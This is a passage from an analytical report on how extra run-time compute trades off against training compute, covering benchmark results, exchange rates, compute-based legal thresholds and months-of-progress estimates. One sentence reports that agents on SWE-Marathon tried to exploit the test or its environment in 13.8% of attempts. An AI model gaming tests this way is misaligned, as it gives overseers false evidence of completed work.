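| HealthBench | +10 | +1* | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

Reach grew on every benchmark, and reliability grew on all but HealthBench. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, reach grew most on the harder tasks. Token use fell less consistently, with clear reductions on four of six benchmarks.

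Comparing token use could be unfair to newer models because they solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens. The institute therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks that every model had solved. Newer models still used fewer tokens on the same four benchmarks, although the reduction on the capture-the-flag tasks shrank from 75% to 60% (own arithmetic). FrontierMath had too few shared tasks for this check.

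These findings help explain how later models reach the same score on smaller budgets, which is the second step in the argument for buying early. If a later model succeeds in four attempts out of five where its predecessor succeeded in one, its average score will pass the predecessor's at a smaller budget, even if each success takes as many tokens as before. Something like this may explain why GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's score with about a ninth of the tokens in Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison.

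Newer models also tend to gain more from a large budget. On TerminalBench, FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag tasks, their scores rose faster with each tenfold increase in budget once they had begun to solve any tasks. Spending more on an old model is therefore a poor way to match a new model with the same large budget, but it has a better chance of matching a new model with a small budget.

Average scores hide the tasks on which newer models do worse than their predecessors. According to AISI, these make up roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Someone who waits for a better model therefore can't be certain it will do their particular job better.

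### Tasks with no known early price

The argument for buying early is limited because a newer model may solve tasks that the old one can't solve at any tested budget. Suppose an old model solves 40 of 100 tasks on a normal budget and 52 on the largest budget tested, while its successor solves 70 on a normal budget. If the successor solves everything the old model could, a buyer could have had 12 of the 30 additional tasks early by paying more. It is unknown what budget, if any, would have let the old model solve the other 18 (own arithmetic, with invented figures).

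Old models may be able to solve some of those tasks at a price nobody has found, partly because the tests involve few attempts. If an old model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, the institute's rule of two successes would class the task as beyond the model's reach 74% of the time, even with ten attempts. A buyer who can reliably check the results would need ten attempts on average to get the same task done (own arithmetic).

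The budget may also have been too small. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, until it had at least 30 million tokens. All of them would have failed it in a test that stopped at 10 million. Longer tasks tend to need more tokens, so any fixed limit affects the longest ones first.

Budgets of this size are not always expensive. McFadyen and colleagues record that earlier tests of The Last Ones, which allowed up to 100 million tokens, had a cost limit of about $80 per attempt. For a valuable task, a buyer could set a budget well above the range the institute covered.

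### MirrorCode and budgets of a billion tokens

Epoch AI and METR tested larger budgets with a benchmark in which a model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its code. Many software benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 of computing per task, even for work that would take a person weeks, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*. In the original study, each attempt had a budget of a billion tokens, except on the largest programs. The public leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days.

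The model can run the original program any number of times, read the documentation and check its work against some of the tests, but it has no internet access. Epoch AI counts a program as solved only if the new version produces exactly the same output on every test, including the tests hidden from the model, which make up 34% of the total on average.

In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer without AI two to 17 weeks. Assuming a 40-hour week, the computing cost about 40 cents to $3 per hour of human work replaced (own arithmetic). The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, just short of the strict definition of success.

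Models produced at least one perfect version of 17 of the 25 programs and came within 1% of a perfect score on four more, according to figures from the study quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026). They never came that close on the remaining four. The hardest was ruff, which checks and formats Python code.

Reports differ on whether the models solved any of the largest programs. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* states that they solved none, but Clark quotes a passage that lists pkl, which has 61,000 lines of code, among the successes. The study may call near-perfect versions successes, as Epoch AI does with gotree. A single attempt at one of the largest programs took 19 days and cost $2,600, and if The Decoder is right, it did not earn a perfect score.

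MirrorCode is unusually well suited to larger budgets because models can check every detail of their work against a working copy of the finished product, which few real jobs provide. The programs are also open source, so models may have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did. It concluded that memorisation may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them.

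Large budgets achieved less on another set of long software tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested leading agents on 20 tasks. Attempts used 27 million tokens on average and up to 877 million, but the agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. In 13.8% of attempts, they tried to exploit the test or its environment instead of doing the work, which makes strict tests even more important.

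MirrorCode also shows that costs change unevenly between models. The Decoder reports that, on the same tasks, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1. Capabilities improved more consistently. Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar tool. Rebuilding gotree, which had no known price in mid-2025, cost $251 a year later.

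## How much run-time computing replaces how much training?

Training and run-time compute both raise a model's scores, so more of one can partly make up for less of the other. The exchange rate is how many orders of magnitude of extra run-time compute replace one order of magnitude of training compute at equal performance. If a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 30 times as many tokens to match a better-trained one, the rate is about 1.5, because 30 is roughly 10^1.5. A lower rate means an early buyer pays less to match a better-trained model.

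### Curves of equal performance

A chart can show this trade-off, with training compute on the horizontal axis and run-time compute per task on the vertical axis, both logarithmic. The combinations that reach a given score form a curve from the top left, where models had little training and work for a long time, to the bottom right, where models had a lot of training and answer quickly.

The simplest version adds training to the straight-line formula for a capability curve:

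score = a × log₁₀(training) + b × log₁₀(run time) + c.

Here b is still the slope of the capability curve, a is the number of points that ten times more training adds, and c is a constant. A model trained with a tenth of the training compute scores a points lower. Each tenfold increase in run-time compute adds b points, so the exchange rate is a/b, the number of tenfold increases needed to catch up.

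Suppose a is 30 and b is 20, so the rate is 1.5, and suppose price is proportional to compute. If a model trained with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations reaches some score for $1 per task, a model trained with 10²⁴ would cost about $32 per task to reach the same score, and one trained with 10²³ would cost $1,000 (own arithmetic, with invented figures).

Under this formula the curve is a straight diagonal line, so even a tiny model could match any other with enough run-time compute. Real curves bend at both ends. At the left end, the model has too little training to reach the score with any amount of run-time compute, because its own capability curve levels off below that score, so the curve of equal performance becomes vertical. At the right end, the curve flattens out because even a very well-trained model has to write at least one short answer. The curve is therefore shaped like an L, with a sloping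 stretch at the corner where one kind of compute can replace the other.

Villalobos and Atkinson call the size of the range over which training and run-time compute can replace each other the span. They count the region where saving one order of magnitude of either kind takes less than six extra orders of magnitude of the other. A buyer needs to know both the exchange rate and the span, since the exchange rate determines how much extra compute each saving requires and the span limits the total saving.

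### From a board game to language models

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training and run-time compute in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing itself, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, and the size of the tree determines the run-time compute. On a nine-by-nine board, Jones varied the tree's size from one position to 512.

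Each tenfold increase in training let him cut the search about 15-fold at the same playing strength, until the search covered only a single position, so the exchange rate is about 1.2. In the middle of the range, ten times more training added about 500 points of Elo, the rating system used in chess. By the formula above, ten times more search must have added about 425 points (own arithmetic).

Jones was surprised that run-time compute could replace training so easily, because a search uses far less compute than a training run. His explanation was that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise.

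Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the Hex analysis and found that the rate depends on how well the program already plays. Among weak players, one order of magnitude of training was equivalent to a little over 1.6 orders of magnitude of run-time compute. Among strong players, 1.6 orders of magnitude of training were equivalent to only 1.1 orders of magnitude of run-time compute, or about 0.7 per order of magnitude of training (own arithmetic). At perfect play, more training could not replace any more run-time compute, because even larger networks needed a certain amount of search.

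They also studied four techniques besides tree search. Two of them, repeated attempts and chains of thought, use more run-time compute. The other two reduce it at the cost of more training: a developer can train a smaller model on more data, or prune a finished model by removing its least important connections and training it again. From all five techniques, they drew these ranges for saving training compute (the last column is own arithmetic):

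| Kind of task | Training compute saved (orders of magnitude) | Run-time compute added (orders of magnitude) | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | about 1 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Reasoning in sequence, or work that splits into easier parts | about 2 | 2–3 | 1–1.5 |
| Answers that are cheap to check, with many attempts in parallel | 3–4 | 5–6 | 1.25–2 |

The range for most language tasks excludes those that require specific facts or narrow skills, such as knowing which words rhyme. Conversely, they expected that using one or two orders of magnitude more training compute would reduce run-time compute by at least one order of magnitude on most tasks.

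The exchange rates in the table are similar. Easy checking hardly changes the computing needed for each step but allows many more steps, so a buyer with a good test can get performance like that of a much larger model.

That conclusion also rests on the weakest evidence. The range of five to six comes from programming contests, where Villalobos and Atkinson extended a fitted curve to twice the range of their data. They had little confidence in the figure. Extra attempts eventually stopped helping on an easier set of mathematics problems, and Villalobos and Atkinson expected programming to level off too. Combining techniques can also extend the span, but techniques that work in the same way interfere with one another. They expected combinations to save no more than two or three orders of magnitude unless answers were easy to check.

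They could not measure chains of thought, the most important technique today, because in 2023 a user could only turn them on or off.

Later writers have turned these results into different rules of thumb. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) takes the 2023 report to mean that doubling training and halving run-time compute leaves performance unchanged, an exchange rate of 1. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) suggests counting each order of magnitude of run-time compute as 0.7 of training, a rate of about 1.4. Elsewhere, Ord cites both Jones and the 2023 report for the claim that 1,000 times more run-time compute matches 100 times more training, a rate of 1.5, although Jones's own figure gives only 225 times. Depending on the rule, a buyer would need to buy 100, 225, about 720 or 1,000 times as much run-time compute per task to match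 a model with 100 times more training (own arithmetic).

### The exchange rate among reasoning models

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimated the rate from recent models while a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The analysis combines test results from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. It groups models by training compute, sorts each group's results by the number of tokens used, and averages the ten best scores at each level of token use.

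On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the group of models trained with about 10²⁵ operations reached a score of 70% using 111,300 tokens for the whole test. The group trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times as many. The post gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but a ratio of 14 is about 1.2 (own arithmetic). On a test of reasoning over long documents, a tenfold difference in training compute corresponded to about a tenfold difference in tokens.

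The uncertainty in the training figures matters more than this discrepancy. Each group covers half an order of magnitude of training compute, so two groups nominally one order of magnitude apart could differ by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. The exchange rate on GPQA-Diamond could therefore be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.3 (own arithmetic), even if every estimate of training compute were right, and for most closed models those estimates are rough.

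Larger models also do more arithmetic per token, so token counts don't measure compute directly. As a rule of thumb, compute per token grows with the square root of training compute, so a model with a tenth of the training compute uses about a third as much compute per token. Fourteen times as many tokens would then take only about 4.5 times as much compute, a rate of 0.7 (own arithmetic). This correction is crude because many recent models depart from the rule. However, the 2023 ranges refer to compute, so their agreement with Ruiloba Portilla's token figure is less convincing than the post suggests.

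The models in each group also come from different developers and different years. If the best models with little training compute are newer, or were trained on the output of larger ones, they will do better than their training compute alone would predict, and the estimate of how much run-time computing it takes to replace training will be too low.

Two OpenAI models with public weights, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a closer comparison. OpenAI released them on the same day, and the larger one took nine times as much training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher at every token budget, but which model gained more from additional tokens depended on the benchmark. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents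 that use tools, the smaller model gained more. Each rate of gain comes from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort, so the ratios are imprecise.

In these results, b differs between the two models, so a single exchange rate doesn't hold. When the larger model gains more from each tenfold increase in run-time compute, the gap between the two grows as both use more, and the smaller model needs ever larger multiples of the larger one's compute to keep up. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that run-time compute replaces training most effectively on harder, longer tasks, where larger models gain more from it. But the gpt-oss slopes suggest that a buyer with a small model would find it hardest to catch up on those tasks.

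### Training a model for heavy use

So far we have assumed that the training run is fixed and only the buyer can adjust. But a developer who knows in advance that customers will make many attempts at each task can also train a different kind of model.

The usual guide to training is the Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 language model. The rule is to use about 20 tokens of training text for each parameter, which is an adjustable number inside the model. This ratio minimises prediction error for a given amount of training compute, but the calculation doesn't include the compute needed to run the model afterwards.

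Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, add that cost in what they call train-to-test scaling laws. With N parameters, D training tokens and k attempts at each task, the approximate costs are:

- training compute = 6 × N × D
- run-time compute per token of answer = 2 × N × k.

A smaller N makes both training and running cheaper, while a larger D adds only to the cost of training. If the run-time budget is fixed, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts. One version of their law describes the error as

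error = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + G/kᵞ,

where E is the part that nothing can remove and the other terms shrink as the model, its training data and the number of attempts grow. Under a fixed run-time budget, a larger N reduces the second term but increases the last, because fewer attempts are affordable. The best model is therefore smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends, and the developer spends the saved training compute on more text. Practitioners call this overtraining. A second version of the law predicts the chance of success directly and recommends even more of it.

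The researchers checked the prediction by training 21 such models and comparing them with conventional ones at equal training and run-time compute. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model, with 37 million parameters, scored 49.9%, while the best conventional model, with 455 million, scored 27.3%. The smaller model was trained on about 115 billion tokens of text instead of nine billion, and the same run-time compute allowed it 27 attempts instead of two (own arithmetic). Overtrained models scored higher on all eight tests, and still did after further training on three of them.

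These scores measure coverage, so part of the small model's advantage comes from having 27 guesses. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the recommendations for larger ones are extrapolations.

Developers are moving toward smaller models trained on more text because small models are cheaper to serve. Ruiloba Portilla found that models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the Chinchilla-recommended size. Run-time compute therefore has a different effect on a modern small model than on an older model of the same size, which was trained on much less text.

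Training can also end early. In *FLOP-Efficient Training*, Amer, Dialameh and colleagues (2026) gave several attempts to copies of small models saved partway through training. On a set of short programming problems, a copy of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama with 92% less training matched the finished model when the copy had eight attempts and the finished model had one. The exchange rate was about 0.8 (own arithmetic), which is unusually favourable because the later part of training had added little. With equal numbers of attempts, the finished model did better.

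The saving disappears if enough people use the model. Let r be the share of the normal training compute that the developer spends, and λ the factor by which each answer becomes more expensive. Amer and colleagues calculate that stopping early saves compute overall as long as

tokens served ≤ 6(1 − r)/(λ − 1) × training tokens.

If the developer uses 40% of the usual compute for a three-trillion-token training run and each answer takes eight times as much compute, total compute stays below the usual amount for about 1.5 billion answers of 1,024 tokens. The 6 in the formula assumes that training on a token takes six times as much compute as producing one. The compute formulas that Roberts and colleagues use put the ratio at three, which halves the limit to about 750 million answers (own arithmetic). Either way, a model for a few specialised buyers can rely on run-time compute much more heavily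 than a model for the general public.

### Reinforcement learning at a different rate

The exchange rates above are mostly for pre-training. Reinforcement learning appears to require a much larger increase in training compute to match the same increase in run-time compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord estimated from the two charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement that a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy on the AIME from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in run-time compute raised it by about 60 points.

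Ord judged the slope for reinforcement learning to be almost exactly half the slope for run-time compute, which makes a/b one half. Ten times more reinforcement learning is then worth about three times more run-time compute, and matching 100 times more run-time compute takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The result depends heavily on how the slopes are read. If a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 33 points instead of 30, matching the 60-point gain from 100 times more run-time compute takes about 4,300 times more reinforcement learning (own arithmetic).

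He found similar slopes in other results. On another version of the AIME, scores rose from about 26% to 88% across OpenAI's o1 and o3 as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. o3, which had about ten times more reinforcement learning than o1, reached the same scores with a third of the tokens. GPT-5 likewise needed about a third of o3's tokens on two benchmarks. That fits the pattern if GPT-5 had ten times more reinforcement learning than o3, but OpenAI has not published the figure, so this comparison adds little independent support.

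Ord then combined this estimate with the exchange rate between pre-training and run-time compute. If 100 times more pre-training is worth 1,000 times more run-time compute, it is worth a million times more reinforcement learning. With Jones's figure of 225 instead of 1,000, the million falls to about 50,000 (own arithmetic). Either increase would now be very expensive, because reinforcement learning gave cheap gains only while it was a small part of training. Once it costs as much as pre-training, as xAI suggested for its model Grok 4, another tenfold increase raises the total training bill 5.5 times. Ord therefore expects most further gains from reinforcement learning to require longer and more expensive work on each task.

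In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agreed that extra run-time compute often seems more efficient than more reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already solve with a larger budget. But it advised treating the 10,000-fold figure with caution, because Ord had read slopes off a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axes. Better algorithms can also change the slope. Epoch AI cites a much smaller-scale experiment in which one method of reinforcement learning improved scores more than twice as fast as another. OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning at the time of o1, when it was a small part of the company's training costs.

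If an improved method doubled the slope for reinforcement learning, matching 100 times more run-time compute would take 100 times more reinforcement learning instead of 10,000 times more (own arithmetic).

The November 2025 version of Ord's essay *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* partly answers the objection about missing numbers. It reproduces a copy of the o1 charts with relative values on the axes, which confirms that each chart covers a hundredfold range. The charts still have few points and depend on one company's early methods.

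The exchange rate between training and run-time computing applies only between models that can already use the longer run time. Ord's own evidence suggests that a model without reinforcement learning could not match one that had plenty of it by working 100 times longer, although the estimate, taken literally, implies that it could. He found that reinforcement learning let one of Anthropic's models make productive use of chains of thought about 30 times longer than before. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning makes some tasks solvable that no amount of run-time computing would have solved.

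### Legal thresholds on training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶, as did a US executive order that has since been rescinded. MIRI's proposed international agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴.

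Ord worries that run-time compute undermines such rules. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, below both legal thresholds, uses 10,000 times more run-time compute and performs like one trained with 10²⁷, an exchange rate of about 1.3. At rates from 1 to 2, the same increase would make the model perform like one trained with 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations (own arithmetic), so the worry does not depend on the exact rate.

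This depends on the model not reaching a plateau first. Villalobos and Atkinson expected most techniques to replace one or two orders of magnitude of training, which would take Ord's model to 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ instead of 10²⁷. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns among models from every half-year studied, and models with more training scored higher at any given token budget. The post concludes that thresholds remain useful but should allow for some gain from run-time compute. In February 2025 Ord wrote that run-time compute threatened to make thresholds unworkable, but by October he saw no need to abandon them, partly because the gains plateau and partly because the largest models benefit from run-time compute too.

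That last argument supports using thresholds to find the most capable models. It is less reassuring to a regulator who wants to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, because smaller models can still reach that level even when larger ones have moved further ahead.

Plateaus also give the least protection where answers are easy to check. Villalobos and Atkinson name hacking as one such field, because an attempted break-in either works or fails. Ruiloba Portilla's data leave out repeated attempts, the technique with the largest span in these fields. The data also show that the number of tokens models can use before their scores peak has generally risen over time. The high cost per task would discourage mass use of an amplified model, but an attacker may need only a few successes.

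*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes that any measure of performance should include run-time compute as well as training compute. Ord objects that a threshold based on both would depend on how people use a model, whereas the present rules classify the model itself. He considers a lower threshold for models trained to use a lot of run-time compute, though this would make the boundary less clear. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the emerging view among researchers is that training compute is useful for a first screening but can't be the only test.

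Another option is to test what a model can do with a large run-time budget. Ord notes that the EU's AI Act already lets regulators designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, and that the accompanying code of practice requires developers to take run-time compute into account. California's law has no equivalent provision, so a model that used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations stays below its threshold however much users spend running it.

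## How many months of progress is a larger budget worth?

The exchange rate with training compute is little use to buyers, because developers seldom say how much compute they used to train a model. A more practical measure is how many months it will take for a normal budget to give the same result that a large budget gives today.

### Two ways to convert a budget into time

The matching method compares two models released at different times. Let B be the newer model's normal budget, and m the multiple of B that the older model needs to reach the same score:

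score of older model at m × B = score of newer model at B.

If the newer model came out g months after the older one, multiplying the budget by m was worth g months. Dividing by the number of tenfold increases in m makes different pairs comparable:

months per tenfold increase = g / log₁₀(m).

If an older model needs 30 times the budget to match one released six months later, a tenfold increase in budget is worth about four months of progress (own arithmetic, with invented figures).

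The rate method takes one model, tested at two budgets, and a measured rate of progress on the same scale:

months = (score at large budget − score at small budget) / (points gained per month).

A time horizon grows by doubling, so there the formula becomes

months = doubling time × log₂(longer horizon / shorter horizon).

Matching works only once the newer model exists. The rate method works for today's best model, but it assumes that progress continues at the measured pace.

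The two methods agree if capability curves are straight, parallel lines. If increasing the budget tenfold adds b points and each month of progress adds v points, both methods value the increase at b/v months. Faster progress therefore makes a larger budget worth fewer months, even when the budget adds as many points as before. The methods disagree when newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones.

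### Twenty times more tokens on cyber tasks

The UK AISI's capture-the-flag tasks suit the rate method well. AISI estimated each model's 80% time horizon at several token budgets, counting only successes within each budget. The horizon at the frontier is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

That sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings. AISI had found that, with the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens, the frontier horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 onwards. The larger budget is therefore worth 2.8 × 4.7, or about 13 months, which is ten months per tenfold increase in budget (own arithmetic). The horizon of a single recent model rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours over the same range of budgets, which is worth about 12 months.

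The doubling time depends on the budget. Among models released in the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months at the small budget, it doubles every 2.9 months at the large one. At that rate, 2.8 doublings take about 8 months (own arithmetic).

For a buyer choosing between paying now and waiting, the relevant figure is 13 months. That is how long a buyer who keeps to 2.5 million tokens has to wait, on the slower trend, for a model that can handle 14-hour tasks. The 8-month figure is relevant to whether an old model with a large budget can still compete. A model from 8 months ago, given 50 million tokens, would handle the 2-hour tasks that today's best model handles with 2.5 million. Both figures are rough, partly because the 4.7 months come from a longer period than the one in which AISI compared the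 slopes.

If the two trends really differ this much, a large budget has become more valuable over time. A year earlier, 20 times more tokens would have raised the horizon about 2.4-fold instead of sevenfold, and a 2.4-fold gain is worth only six months of progress at the slower trend (own arithmetic).

The tokens a task needs rise roughly in proportion to the time it takes a skilled person, so 20 times as many tokens would lengthen the horizon about 20-fold if tokens were the only limit. That would be worth 20 months of progress (own arithmetic). Even the sevenfold increase is smaller than that, so limited ability evidently held the models back on some of the longer tasks.

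### What OpenAI's Pro versions add

Larger budgets appear to be worth far fewer months of progress on a broader measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI fits a curve for each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score. The leading models have gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, or 1.25 a month. Epoch AI lists separate values for four OpenAI models and their more expensive Pro versions. The last two columns are this report's calculations.

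| Model | Standard | Pro | Gap (points) | Gap in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 150.48 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.75 | 154.72 | 0.97 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.22 | 157.91 | 1.69 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.63 | 161.29 | 2.66 | 2.1 |

According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*, GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5 but processes reasoning tokens in parallel. OpenAI has disclosed few details about how it built GPT-5.5, so price is the best available guide to how much more computing the Pro version uses. At OpenAI's list prices, a Pro token cost 12 times as much as a standard token for the first three models and six times as much for GPT-5.5. The ratio fell because the standard price roughly doubled between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while the Pro price did not change.

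Paying 12 times as much therefore bought between 12 days and six weeks of progress on this index. The gap has grown with each model, as expected if newer models make better use of extra computing, but the margins of error are several times larger than any of the gaps. GPT-5 Pro also reached developers two months after GPT-5, whereas the models in each of the other pairs came out together.

Using a different rate of progress changes the estimate little. The standard versions gained 8.6 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or about 12 points a year. At that rate, the Pro versions are worth 0.5 to 2.6 months of progress (own arithmetic).

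The comparison probably understates what a larger budget can do, because it starts from a budget that is already large. Epoch AI's table gives each model one value for all its effort settings, which control how long it reasons, so GPT-5.5 has 158.63 points at both the low setting and the highest. The gap between standard and Pro therefore leaves out any gain from raising effort from low to high. The index also does not hold budgets fixed over time. If developers' rising use of run-time compute accounts for some of the 15 points a year, progress at a constant budget is slower than that, and a Pro version is worth more months than the table shows.

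An average over many benchmarks also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives scores for the standard and Pro versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which came out seven weeks apart. A buyer in March 2026 could get better results than standard GPT-5.4 gave by paying for GPT-5.4 Pro immediately or by waiting for GPT-5.5. The table compares the two gains and converts the gain from Pro into time (own arithmetic). BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web.

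| Benchmark | Gain from GPT-5.4 Pro (points) | Gain from GPT-5.5 (points) | Value of Pro in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 (the hardest) | 10.9 | 8.3 | 2.1 |
| BrowseComp | 6.6 | 1.7 | 6 |

GPT-5.4 Pro still led standard GPT-5.5 on Tier 4 and BrowseComp when GPT-5.5 was released. Most Tier 4 scores are multiples of 1/48, which suggests that the lead there is about one problem. The six-month estimate for BrowseComp mainly reflects GPT-5.5's small improvement on that benchmark. If GPT-5.5 had gained 3.4 points instead of 1.7, the estimate for the same Pro version would have been three months.

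A larger budget can also be worth more when answers can be checked. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 15.5 points when the software gave models feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it did not. At any given rate of progress, the same increase is therefore worth almost twice as many months to a buyer who can provide that feedback. On HealthBench, the increase is worth almost nothing with or without feedback.

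### Matching older models to newer ones

ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, publishes the cost per task alongside many of its scores, which makes the matching method possible. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to the puzzles OpenAI used when it presented o3. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two people from the general public solved each task.

 

There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2*, a public list of results, shows GPT-5.4 Pro at 83.3% on these puzzles, the same score GPT-5.5 reached at high effort seven weeks later. GPT-5.4 Pro cost six times as much per token as GPT-5.5. If both models used about the same number of tokens per puzzle, m is 6, g is 1.6 months, and a tenfold increase in spending was worth about two months (own arithmetic).

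For other pairs, costs have been published for both models. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that on ARC-AGI-1, the original puzzles, Grok 4 cost about $1 per task and GPT-5 $0.51 for similar scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed GPT-5.6 Sol one point below Claude Fable 5 on its index of many tests, and Sol cost about a third as much.

Two further pairs compare an older model run on an unusually large budget with Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* (Knoop, 2025) lists a system that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its answers and scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2 for $30 per task. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, at about $27 per task, and 88% with 1,024 attempts. The larger run used 172 times as much computing,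 which implies about $4,600 per task (own arithmetic). The scores and costs for Opus 4.8 come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

The last three columns of the table are this report's own calculations.

| Older option | Newer option | Cost ratio | Months between | Months per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, about 68% on ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-5, 65.7% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
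| Claude Fable 5, 60 on the Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.6 Sol, 59 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with refinement, 54% on ARC-AGI-2 | Opus 4.8, 62.2% | 18 | 6 | under 5 |
| o3 with 1,024 attempts, 88% on ARC-AGI-1 | Opus 4.8, 88.0% | 6,900 | 17 | under 5 |

Much of the cost difference in the first two rows may come from the companies' different token prices, so these rows show the value of a higher price more than the value of a larger budget. The last two rows give upper limits on the number of months, because other models may have matched the older option before Opus 4.8 did. Tuning o3 to the benchmark also made its score cheaper to reach.

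These pairs give far fewer months of progress per tenfold increase than Epoch AI's comparison on FrontierMath. In that comparison, GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's performance eight months later at about a third of the cost. This is equivalent to 17 months per tenfold increase in spending, but only about nine per tenfold increase in tokens (own arithmetic).

The choice of unit can even reverse the result. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer output tokens than its predecessor on the company's index but cost about 20% more to run. The older model therefore had the larger budget in tokens but the smaller one in dollars. A buyer should calculate m in money, and a researcher studying how efficiently models reason should use tokens.

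### The starting budget and the top of the scale

Opus 4.8 and its successor Opus 5 show what happens when the published curves never meet. On ARC-AGI-2, Opus 4.8 scored as follows:

| Effort | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1.68 | 62.2% |
| Medium | $2.39 | 71.7% |
| High | $2.74 | 72.1% |

Opus 5 came out eight weeks later and scored 88.3% at high effort, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). No published setting of Opus 4.8 comes close, and extending its curve does not give a usable estimate of how much more spending would match that score. A straight line through the low and high settings suggests that closing the 16-point gap would cost 2.2 times as much as high effort, or about $6 per task. A line through the medium and high settings suggests about 220 times as much, or $600 (own arithmetic). Opus 4.8 might also level off below 88.3%. ARC Prize could not test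 its highest setting because requests to the model timed out.

The rate method still works for this pair, and it shows that the value of a larger budget depends on the starting budget. Opus 5 came 57 days after Opus 4.8 and scored 16.2 points higher at the same effort setting. At that pace, moving Opus 4.8 from low to medium effort cost 42% more and was worth 33 days of progress. Moving it from medium to high cost another 15% and was worth about a day and a half (own arithmetic).

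The amount of time a given percentage-point gain represents also depends on the starting score. GPT-5 scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2 in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% in April 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November. The table shows how long OpenAI's models took, on average, to gain five points in each period (own arithmetic).

| Period | Change in score | Time per five points |
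|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to April 2026 | 9.9% to 85.0% | 17 days |
| April to July 2026 | 85.0% to 92.5% | 7 weeks |
| July to November 2026 | 92.5% to 95.8% | 6.5 months |

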